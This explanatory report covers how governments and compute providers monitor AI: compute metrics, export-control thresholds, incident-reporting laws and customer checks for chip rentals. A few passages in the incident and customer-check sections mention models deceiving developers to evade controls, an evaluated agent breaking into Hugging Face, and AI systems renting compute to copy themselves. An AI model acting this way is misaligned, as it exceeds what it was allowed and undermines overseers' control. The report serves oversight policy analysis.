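# Monitoring AI compute and AI use: reporting duties, customer checks, detection and enforcement

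## What does it mean to monitor AI compute and AI use?

Monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) means gathering information about the chips that AI systems run on, the jobs those chips perform, and what people do with the finished systems. Governments gather some of this information under legal powers. Companies that rent out the hardware or operate the models also gather a good deal of it, since they already hold the records. A government may want to keep advanced chips away from a rival state, or to learn about a powerful new model before it goes on sale, while a company may want to catch a customer who uses its model for fraud.

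Governments have only recently taken an interest in monitoring AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that before an executive order in October 2023, the US government usually learned of an advanced model only after its developer announced it. Much of the effort since then has focused on *compute*, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models.

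### Training, inference and clusters

A model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. In *training*, chips run huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjust the weights until its predictions improve. *Inference* is the use of the trained model to compute a prediction, such as the next word of an answer, from an input, such as a question.

One training run needs far more compute than one inference, but inference uses more compute in total because popular models serve millions of people. Sastry and colleagues cite Google's estimate that inference accounted for 60% of the energy it used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. Both estimates predate ChatGPT, so they are a weak guide to the split today.

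For a monitor, the important difference between training a model and using it is how concentrated the hardware is. A big training run occupies a large installation for weeks or months, while a single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips. So an inspector who looks for large concentrations of hardware will probably find the training run but can easily miss the copy.

Such an installation is a *cluster*, meaning many chips joined by fast network links that work as one machine. Definitions differ on whether the chips must be in one place. Sastry and colleagues count any amount of compute that functions as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses a narrower definition. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes a "supercomputer"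 as typically having thousands of processor cores that work in parallel in the same location over a high-speed connection, and excludes computers that communicate over long distances through the internet. If a developer managed to train a model across scattered sites, those sites would be a cluster under Sastry and colleagues' definition but not a supercomputer under the BIS one.

### How to measure compute

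The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second. People often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPS" can stand for either. The size of a run equals the cluster's speed multiplied by the number of seconds it works.

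The Nvidia H100, a chip for data centres, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. By early 2024 Amazon had announced a cluster of 20,000 of them. At full speed that cluster performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. It would take about 58 days at that speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which the 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government. Clusters run slower in practice because chips wait for data and for one another. At half speed the same job would take just under four months.

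The full-speed run takes about 28 million chip-hours, the unit in which chip rental is billed. A *compute provider*, a company that rents out access to chips in its data centres, has to count chip-hours to charge for them. It can therefore use the invoice to work out the largest size a customer's run could have been, without reading the customer's code. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its case for involving providers on this kind of information, which providers largely have already.

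A bare count of operations has a weakness, because operations are not all alike. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and a chip gets through short numbers faster than long ones. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit rate. A seller could thus double the apparent speed of a chip by quoting a different number format. *Total processing performance* (TPP), the measure that US export controls apply to chips, deals with this by multiplying the speed by the bit length:

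TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

H100 at 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H100 at 16 bits: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The chip has a TPP of about 15,800 in both formats.

Chip datasheets can mislead readers about speed. A footnote from NVIDIA (2024) explains that the starred speeds for the H100 assume "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros, and fall by half without it. A more exact edition from NVIDIA lists the starred 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, or 1,979 trillion without sparsity. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, points out that the chip does not really do twice as much arithmetic, because two out of every four values are zero and need no computation.

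Putting the starred speed into the formula would give the H100 a TPP of 31,664, an error with legal consequences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000, provided that their memory bandwidth is also below a limit and the exporter meets several conditions. Officials presume a refusal for chips above the TPP limit. The H100's correct TPP is below that limit, but the advertised speed would put it above. Export licence applicants must also state a total TPP for each item they ship by adding up the TPP of every chip, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. The total for a thousand H100s is about 15.8 million.

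### Why compute is easier to watch than data or algorithms

AI developers need compute, data and algorithms. A regulator could in principle try to track any of these, but data and algorithms are harder to control because they are information. Once someone has downloaded a dataset or a research paper, removing the original from the internet does not remove their copy. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects. While one user occupies a chip, another cannot use it, and whoever possesses it can cut off everyone else by pulling out a cable.

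Large numbers of chips are also conspicuous. A standard eight-chip H100 system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so Sastry and colleagues calculate that Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster would need more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A cluster that size requires a power connection, permits and a very large building. Sastry and colleagues also cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

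Advanced AI chips also come from a small number of manufacturers. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes approximately 90% of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on a single Dutch supplier, ASML, for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. A government that can impose rules on a handful of firms can therefore regulate most of the world's chip supply, and no comparable bottleneck exists for data.

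The claim by Sastry and colleagues that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified" seems right for chips in a warehouse but is much less convincing for a training run. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on figures that developers reported about themselves. None had an independent technical means of confirming those figures, or of establishing that a developer had disclosed every run. Satellite images may show that a data centre exists, but most large data centres hold ordinary computing equipment, and the images will not reveal which models run inside.

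Compute is also only an approximate guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, and some specialised systems perform impressively with little compute. A trained model is also a file that anyone who obtains it can copy and run elsewhere, so Sastry and colleagues rate it low on detectability, along with data and algorithms. This is the main argument for monitoring developers before and during training, when the activity is still large and tied to a physical location.

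### The five parts of a monitoring regime

Any monitoring regime needs a trigger, an event or size that brings somebody under the rules. It also needs a duty to collect or report certain information, a recipient for that information, a way to check that it is true, and a sanction for people who fail to report or lie. Proposals for AI often specify the trigger in great detail but leave the check vague. Such a regime works well for honest developers, but they are perhaps not the main concern.

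AI customer checks borrow directly from banking. Heim and colleagues observe that international standards against money laundering require financial institutions to keep records, verify identities and act against illicit financial flows. When a customer opens an account, the bank must carry out a *know-your-customer* (KYC) check to establish who the customer is and, if the customer is a company, who owns or controls it. If a transaction later looks suspicious, the bank must file a suspicious-activity report.

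Banking therefore has two triggers, one mechanical and one that depends on judgement. The bank keeps identity records on its own files but sends suspicious-activity reports to a government financial-intelligence unit, which in the United States is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The state mostly monitors the banks, which in turn monitor their customers. Supervisors check compliance by examining a bank's files and procedures, and a bank that neglects its duties faces fines and, in serious cases, prosecution.

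Ansari compares customer checks for compute to those in finance. Before renting out chips on a large scale, a provider would establish a customer's identity, beneficial owners and stated purpose. The 2023 executive order partly took this approach for foreign customers of US providers. It also called for reports, but based on the quantity of compute rather than a provider's suspicion.

The analogy holds well for evasion. A money launderer may split a large sum into small deposits at several banks, and Ansari warns that a customer turned away by one provider can spread the work over several providers or countries. The analogy is weaker for monitoring, because compute providers see less than banks do. A bank sees a payment's amount, sender and recipient, which is most of what an investigator wants to know. A compute provider sees how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can probably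 work out whether the job was training or inference. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot learn what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

The chip rule of January 2026 is an AI example with the same five parts. The trigger is an application to export chips of the H200 class (the H200 is a close relative of the H100) to China or Macau. The exporter must certify the chips' specifications, show that US customers will not face a shortage, and confirm that the buyer has strict KYC procedures. The exporter sends these certifications to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Before shipment, a US laboratory with no financial interest in the sale tests the chips, or a sample it selects itself. If the exporter does not supply or promise the certification, officials review the application under a presumption of denial.

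The laboratory test is a serious check on what a chip can do, but it doesn't cover how the chip is used after delivery. To monitor that use, the bureau relies on the buyer's promise to screen remote users, although it also claims the power to confirm the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate.

### Chips, workloads and users

Export licences cover chips. A regulator can instead monitor *workloads*, the jobs that a cluster runs, or the people who use a finished model. The three need separate treatment because controlling one does not control the others. A company barred from buying an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in another country. A commenter raised this problem with the Bureau of Industry and Security in the 2023 rulemaking, and the bureau replied that it shared the concern. Workload records reveal little about a person who asks an existing model for help with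 a crime, because a single conversation uses very little compute. Often only the company that operates the model is in a position to notice.

Monitors come in two kinds. A *state monitor* is a public authority that watches under legal powers. A *private monitor* is a company or an auditor that watches under a contract or because the law has delegated the task to it. Such delegation is common outside AI. Airlines verify passengers' identities, and in some countries telephone and internet companies must keep records of their customers' activity. Compute providers already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

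| Object | What a monitor can learn | Example of a state monitor | Example of a private monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Performance, number, owner, location | An export-control agency that licenses sales | A laboratory that tests chips before export |
| Workloads | Type of job, amount of compute | An authority that receives notices of large training runs | A compute provider that meters chip-hours |
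| Users | Requests, answers, sometimes identity | A police force that receives a company's report about a user | An AI company that examines conversations with its model |

Some companies would have to monitor themselves. Google and Meta train models in data centres that they own, so they have no outside provider to check their use. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both had close partnerships with the cloud companies that supplied their chips, a closer relationship than a bank has with most of its depositors. Heim and colleagues would therefore extend a provider's duties to its internal use of compute, so that a company could not avoid the rules by using its own data centres.

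## What must AI developers report to governments?

The United States made an early attempt to have AI developers report to the government. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing or planning the largest models, and from anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws and a bill before Congress still use its main threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

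### The US order and its thresholds

Model developers had to report what training they had under way or planned, how they protected it from intruders, and who owned and who held the model's weights. They also had to report the results of *red-team* tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or help with something dangerous. Until the government wrote guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Cluster owners had to report only the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster.

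A *compute threshold* is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. The order set one threshold at 10²⁶ operations for models in general and another at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order does not explain why the biological threshold is a thousand times lower, but these models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would probably have missed them.

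The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data centre with fast links between the machines. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s at the chip's 16-bit speed, about 50,500 at its 8-bit speed, or about 25,000 at the advertised 8-bit speed, which assumes sparsity. The order did not specify which speed to use, so an owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued that they were above or below the threshold.

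Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster also fell below the threshold on any of these counts, though it could finish a reportable run in about four months. For such a run, the government would have depended on the developer's report alone.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

The Commerce Department began with a mandatory survey, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sent out on 26 January 2024. In September 2024, the bureau proposed replacing this one-time survey with regular reports. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations, acquiring a cluster above the reporting threshold, or planning to do either within six months. An email due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October.

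The email would contain little detail, but the bureau would reply with detailed questions about training, security, model weights and test results. The company would have 30 days to answer, then 14 days to supply anything missing and seven days to clarify anything unclear. A company whose reportable activity stopped would have to confirm this to the bureau for seven quarters in a row.

The bureau also specified that cluster speeds exclude sparsity, which rules out the 25,000-chip reading, but it did not settle whether to use 8-bit or 16-bit speeds. It raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, so a developer could no longer have escaped the cluster rule simply by spreading its machines over neighbouring buildings.

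The rule would have affected few companies. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that responding would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If all 15 had to report, that would be about 330 hours each, which is not much for a company that can afford a 10²⁶-operation training run. The bureau also said that the model threshold was above the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use, so it would mainly have applied to the next generation of models.

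The rule's legal basis was fairly weak. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about American industry's ability to support national defence. The bureau therefore had to justify AI safety reports as a kind of industrial survey. It argued, for instance, that the government needed to know whether arms manufacturers could rely on the new models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *US Department Of Commerce Issues Proposal To Require Reporting* (2024), expected the reports to inform further controls as well.

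A president can revoke an executive order at any time. In November 2024, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal. Two months later, the president revoked the order on which the rule was based, and the bureau never issued a final version. The United States has had no general federal duty to report large training runs since then.

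### Duties in Europe and the US states

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model above this threshold is presumed to pose *systemic risk*, meaning its capabilities are strong enough to cause harm across the EU market. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before they use them, so the notice may well be due before training has finished.

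A developer may contest the presumption in its notice by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as the number of its users. These exceptions let the Commission correct errors that a plain cut-off would leave in place, but they also require it to study smaller models.

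Developers of general-purpose models must also keep a technical file that includes the number of parameters, the training compute and the energy used. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If a model with systemic risk is involved in a serious incident, the developer must report to the AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

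"Undue delay" is open to interpretation. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. A developer that has not signed the code must still report, but it can dispute how soon it has to do so.

In the United States, the states have taken over setting reporting requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the copy of the statute at Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain-language description, and whether the incident involved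 internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Companies often use a new model internally for months before they sell it, and outsiders have almost no information about it during this time.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, groups Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related" statutes on frontier safety. The bill would have barred states from adding duties in that field on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

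| Law | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model notice | General-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evidence that the model meets the threshold; any argument that it poses no systemic risk | European Commission | Two weeks from reaching the line, or from learning that the model will reach it |
| EU AI Act, incidents | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Relevant facts and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
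| California SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident with a model above 10²⁶ operations | Date, reasons, short description, whether internal use was involved | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| California SB 53, imminent danger | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclosure of the incident | An authority with jurisdiction, such as the police | 24 hours |
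| California SB 53, internal use | Developer above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident with a model above 10²⁶ operations | Date, reasons, short description | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

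Developers must notify the European Commission that a large model exists or soon will. California's SB 53 does not require them to tell the state that they are planning a large training run, so the state hears from a developer when something has gone wrong, when a summary is due, or when the company publishes the safety documents that the law requires. In this respect, the 2023 executive order was closer to the EU's approach than to the state laws that adopted its compute threshold.

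### Estimating the size of a training run

Developers need to know whether a planned run will cross a line, and a standard estimate gives them a good idea:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The *parameters* are mostly the model's weights, and a *token* is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, because the chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. Adjusting the model after an error takes roughly four more, because the chip passes the error back through the model and calculates how every parameter should change.

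How developers count operations matters legally. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, and a developer that counted this step as one operation would report half the true figure. Under a note in the bureau's 2024 proposed rule, the combined step counts as two operations.

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

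6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result is more than three times the EU threshold but only 36% of SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On these figures, the developer must notify the Commission, but SB 53 does not apply. The developer would have to train the same model on almost 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

The formula counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model might have two trillion parameters but use 400 billion for any one token. Using the total in the formula would give 1.8 × 10²⁶, five times the correct figure, and would wrongly put the model above the American threshold.

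Companies often keep the numbers of parameters and tokens secret, so an outsider usually knows neither. The alternative is to estimate the compute from the hardware. Amazon's 20,000 H100s, running at half their 16-bit speed, would take about six weeks to complete this run. A compute provider could make that estimate from its own records, but the Commission would have to take the developer's word or request the file.

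### What the estimate leaves out

The formula describes *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers now follow it with long periods of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Both generating the attempts and training on them take compute. If generating each token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes another six, the 400-billion-parameter model uses 3.2 × 10¹² operations per token. About 20 trillion such tokens would add 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations and bring the total to 10²⁶.

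SB 53's compute threshold covers later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer that stops counting at the end of pre-training could therefore exceed the threshold without noticing, or claim not to have noticed.

*Distillation* is harder to deal with. A developer uses a large model, the teacher, to produce training text for a smaller one, the student. By the formula, training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of this text takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is far below either threshold, even though the student gains some of the much larger teacher's ability.

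Under the preamble to the EU AI Act, the compute total includes generating synthetic data. If a 400-billion-parameter teacher model generates 10 trillion tokens to train a student model, that takes about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the student brings the total to 9.8 × 10²⁴, just short of the 10²⁵ threshold. The far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher is not counted unless the Commission decides otherwise.

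No training threshold counts the compute used to run the finished model. A model may do better on a hard problem if it can reason for longer, or make many attempts and combine them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this improvement "inference gain". They cite an experiment in which a technique of this kind brought Qwen3-4B, which has only about four billion parameters, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. In another comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

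Software around a model can have a similar effect. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues call such improvements "systems gain" and point out that once a good method is published, others can copy it for little money. "Asset gain" comes from giving a model something its developer never had, such as classified data. A developer can't include much of this in a report before release, because it hasn't happened yet.

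These are strong objections to relying on training compute alone, but weaker ones to having a threshold at all. A regulator that wants notice before a model is finished cannot yet test its capabilities, but the developer already knows roughly how much compute it has reserved. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, would keep rules about models and add others, including rules for whole companies and for cloud services.

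A second test is the cost of training. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would cover systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If an H100 chip rents for about $1.80 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, $100 million buys about 10²⁶ operations. When rental prices fall, the same sum buys more operations, so a dollar threshold allows more computing unless Congress lowers it.

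### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The previous month, OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would copy the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then stop states from setting different rules.

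The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification towards it. This definition closes the first gap in the 6 × parameters × tokens estimate but does not mention synthetic data. It also leaves some doubt about whether a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's very large model has trained a frontier model, since the original run counts towards the total.

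The bill would require every developer above the threshold to publish a report with each new model and notify a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security of critical safety incidents. A developer counts as "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Large developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. For "very large" developers, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, the bill adds continuous assessment by a licensed outside body.

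The spending test seems better targeted than California's revenue test. A new laboratory may have billions from investors, a very capable model and hardly any sales. It would fall well below California's $500 million threshold but could reach the federal bill's large tier with a single modest product.

Through registration, the government would learn who the developers are, where they have offices and who owns them, but not when a training run begins. The bill follows California in dropping the part of the 2023 order that gave officials advance notice.

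Under the bill, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and consider advances in algorithms and hardware, but may only raise them. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold, but only Congress could do that. The EU Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold without a new law.

Section 9, the most contentious part, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would instead set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws and preserving more protective ones. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the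 full text.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also widen incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work, and submit it to audits. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

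None of this is law. The bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later step. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this one hasn't passed by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

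### Which incidents count

A short reporting deadline is of little use if the law's definition of an incident excludes what happened. Under California's SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, uses almost the same list without that condition. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it under the FRONTIER Act but not under this part of SB 53.

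Both texts also cover harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured or damage exceeds $1 billion. They also cover a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI evaluation. The breach prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed it and would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But its definitions would probably have excluded the breach. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast observed, the breach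 began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because it has no testing exception for loss of control and requires incident reports to state whether internal use was involved. But the bill never defines "loss of control", so a developer could claim that an agent was under control throughout if it did what its evaluation encouraged.

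The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from June, would require developers to report near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm, for example because the user lacked the skill or intent to go further. This provision would not apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the harm. That exclusion seems sensible, because a regulator learns more from a failure that happened to be harmless than from a routine refusal of a dangerous request.

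### What the deadline is for

OpenAI knew in August 2026 about a breach of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reported it to Australia on 10 September. The delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI learned of the breach.

Unlike an AI company, the people who run a breached patient portal can close the hole, save the server logs before the system overwrites them, find out whose records were exposed, and warn those patients, but only once they know about the breach. A reporting deadline limits how long an AI company that knows about it can keep them waiting, whether the company delays because of its lawyers, its public image, or a sincere wish to finish the investigation first.

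On these dates, OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline like New York's even if it had discovered the breach on 31 August. It would have met a 15-day deadline like California's only if it had discovered the breach on or after 26 August. The difference between the two deadlines therefore matters in practice, at least for incidents in which somebody else has to repair the damage.

The argument for a longer deadline is that early reports are often wrong. After three days, a company may not know how an intruder got in or what a model did, and officials who receive many reports of poorly understood incidents may miss the serious one. Allowing corrections reduces this problem. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer amend its report, and the EU code of practice provides for an initial report followed by updates. The initial report can then be short, since its purpose is to start the response.

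Reporting deadlines differ in when they start as well as in how long they are. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. The FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours from when they learn "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. This trigger is stricter because a company could not delay the deadline by refusing to conclude what the facts already make obvious. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the bill would require a report to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

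These deadlines probably would not have helped Australia. Ordinary incident reports go to the government that made the law, which could be California, New York, the EU or, under the federal bill, the US government. The FRONTIER Act would confine the reports to officials with a specific need to know, allow state attorneys general to opt in, and give Congress anonymised totals once a year from 2028. It would not require anyone to tell a foreign government that a model had entered its systems. Unless that government has its own reporting law, it depends on the company or another government to tell it.

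## How are customers checked when they rent computing power?

Reporting laws depend on developers to come forward. When a developer rents chips, the compute provider has the contract and invoices, and could tell the government about a large job even if the developer didn't. Some proposals for customer checks would use this information to find out who is training large models. The newest US rule instead aims to deny companies from certain countries access to large numbers of advanced chips.

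### The Egan and Heim scheme

In 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed requiring them to verify customers who rent enough compute to train a leading model. A provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and check them against government registries. It would also identify the company's *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control it, and collect their dates of birth and home addresses. The paper uses the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it.

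The customer would describe in general terms how it planned to use the compute, and the provider would look into any companies the customer sublet it to. The provider would record the sales it refused as well as those it made, so an investigator could later see who had tried to buy.

The scheme would not affect most customers. Egan and Heim suggest a starting threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached at the time. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so compliance would add little to the costs of a customer working at that scale. The government would review the threshold regularly and could lower it as algorithms improved, or raise it as defences against misuse improved.

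To apply a threshold of this kind, a provider has to keep a running count of each customer's use. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, as in the EU. An H100 can perform at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations in an hour, so reaching the threshold takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours. A customer with 4,000 H100s uses 96,000 chip-hours a day and could reach it in 29 days. At 40% of peak speed, which is more realistic, the same job would take 73 days. But the provider's bill shows only the hours, so to be safe the provider has to assume full speed.

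Egan and Heim want providers to start the checks before a customer crosses the threshold. For example, a provider could set an alert at half the total, which this customer would trigger after about two weeks.

A running count of chip-hours does not distinguish training from inference. A company that runs a popular chatbot on rented chips will eventually exceed any fixed total, even if it never trains a model. Egan and Heim limit their scheme to model development and suggest that providers look at the type of cluster, the network between the chips and the pattern of hours, which all tend to differ between training and inference. The customer specifies much of this in its order, so the provider would not have to read any code or data.

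Providers would report a customer to the government if it matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include appearing on a US sanctions list, having an unclear source of funding, or requesting far more compute than leading models typically need. They could also include links to a country of concern, such as a director's current affiliation with a research institution there. That last sign seems likely to apply to many ordinary academics, so the effect on them would depend heavily on what officials did with the reports.

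The scheme also uses a provider's power to cut off a customer. Once a chip has left the country, the seller cannot get it back or control its use, but a provider can end a rental at any time. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They thought a ban would cost American companies business and push Chinese developers towards their own chips or other suppliers, so the US government would learn less about them. They preferred to require a licence only for above-threshold rentals to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

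Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that an AI system might try to rent computing power for itself, for instance to run copies of its own program. This possibility has become less speculative since 2023. Identity checks that require a real legal entity would also make this harder, though a system that could deceive or hire a person might still get through.

### The cloud proposal of January 2024

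The Commerce Department proposed its own customer checks in January 2024. They stem from an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks in the SolarWinds attack. The order required the department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Industry resistance stalled the work until President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave it a second purpose.

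Under the draft, as described in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), providers would have collected foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and identified each account's beneficial owners. They would also have reported any foreign customer who used their service to train a large AI model. The report would have covered the expected amount of compute, the start and completion dates, the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including past breaches.

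The identity checks were much broader than Egan and Heim's because they applied to foreign customers regardless of how much compute they rented. Only the training reports were limited to large models. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so an American with a small website might have had to prove where he lived.

The draft covered resellers, which buy capacity from a cloud company and sell it on. It also let the department take "special measures" against malicious customers by ordering a provider to close an account or refuse to open one.

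Providers would have struggled to fill in some of the form, since they do not normally know how a customer tests its models or whether someone has broken into its systems. Allison and Triolo expected providers to rely on what customers told them, in which case part of the provider's report would have been the customer's own account.

The department planned to finish the rule by the end of 2024 but had not done so when Biden left office in January 2025. That month, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which was the legal basis for the training reports. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they relied on an order Trump himself had issued in 2021. The next binding rule on rented compute came from export controls and covered data centres abroad.

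### When does a data centre need a licence?

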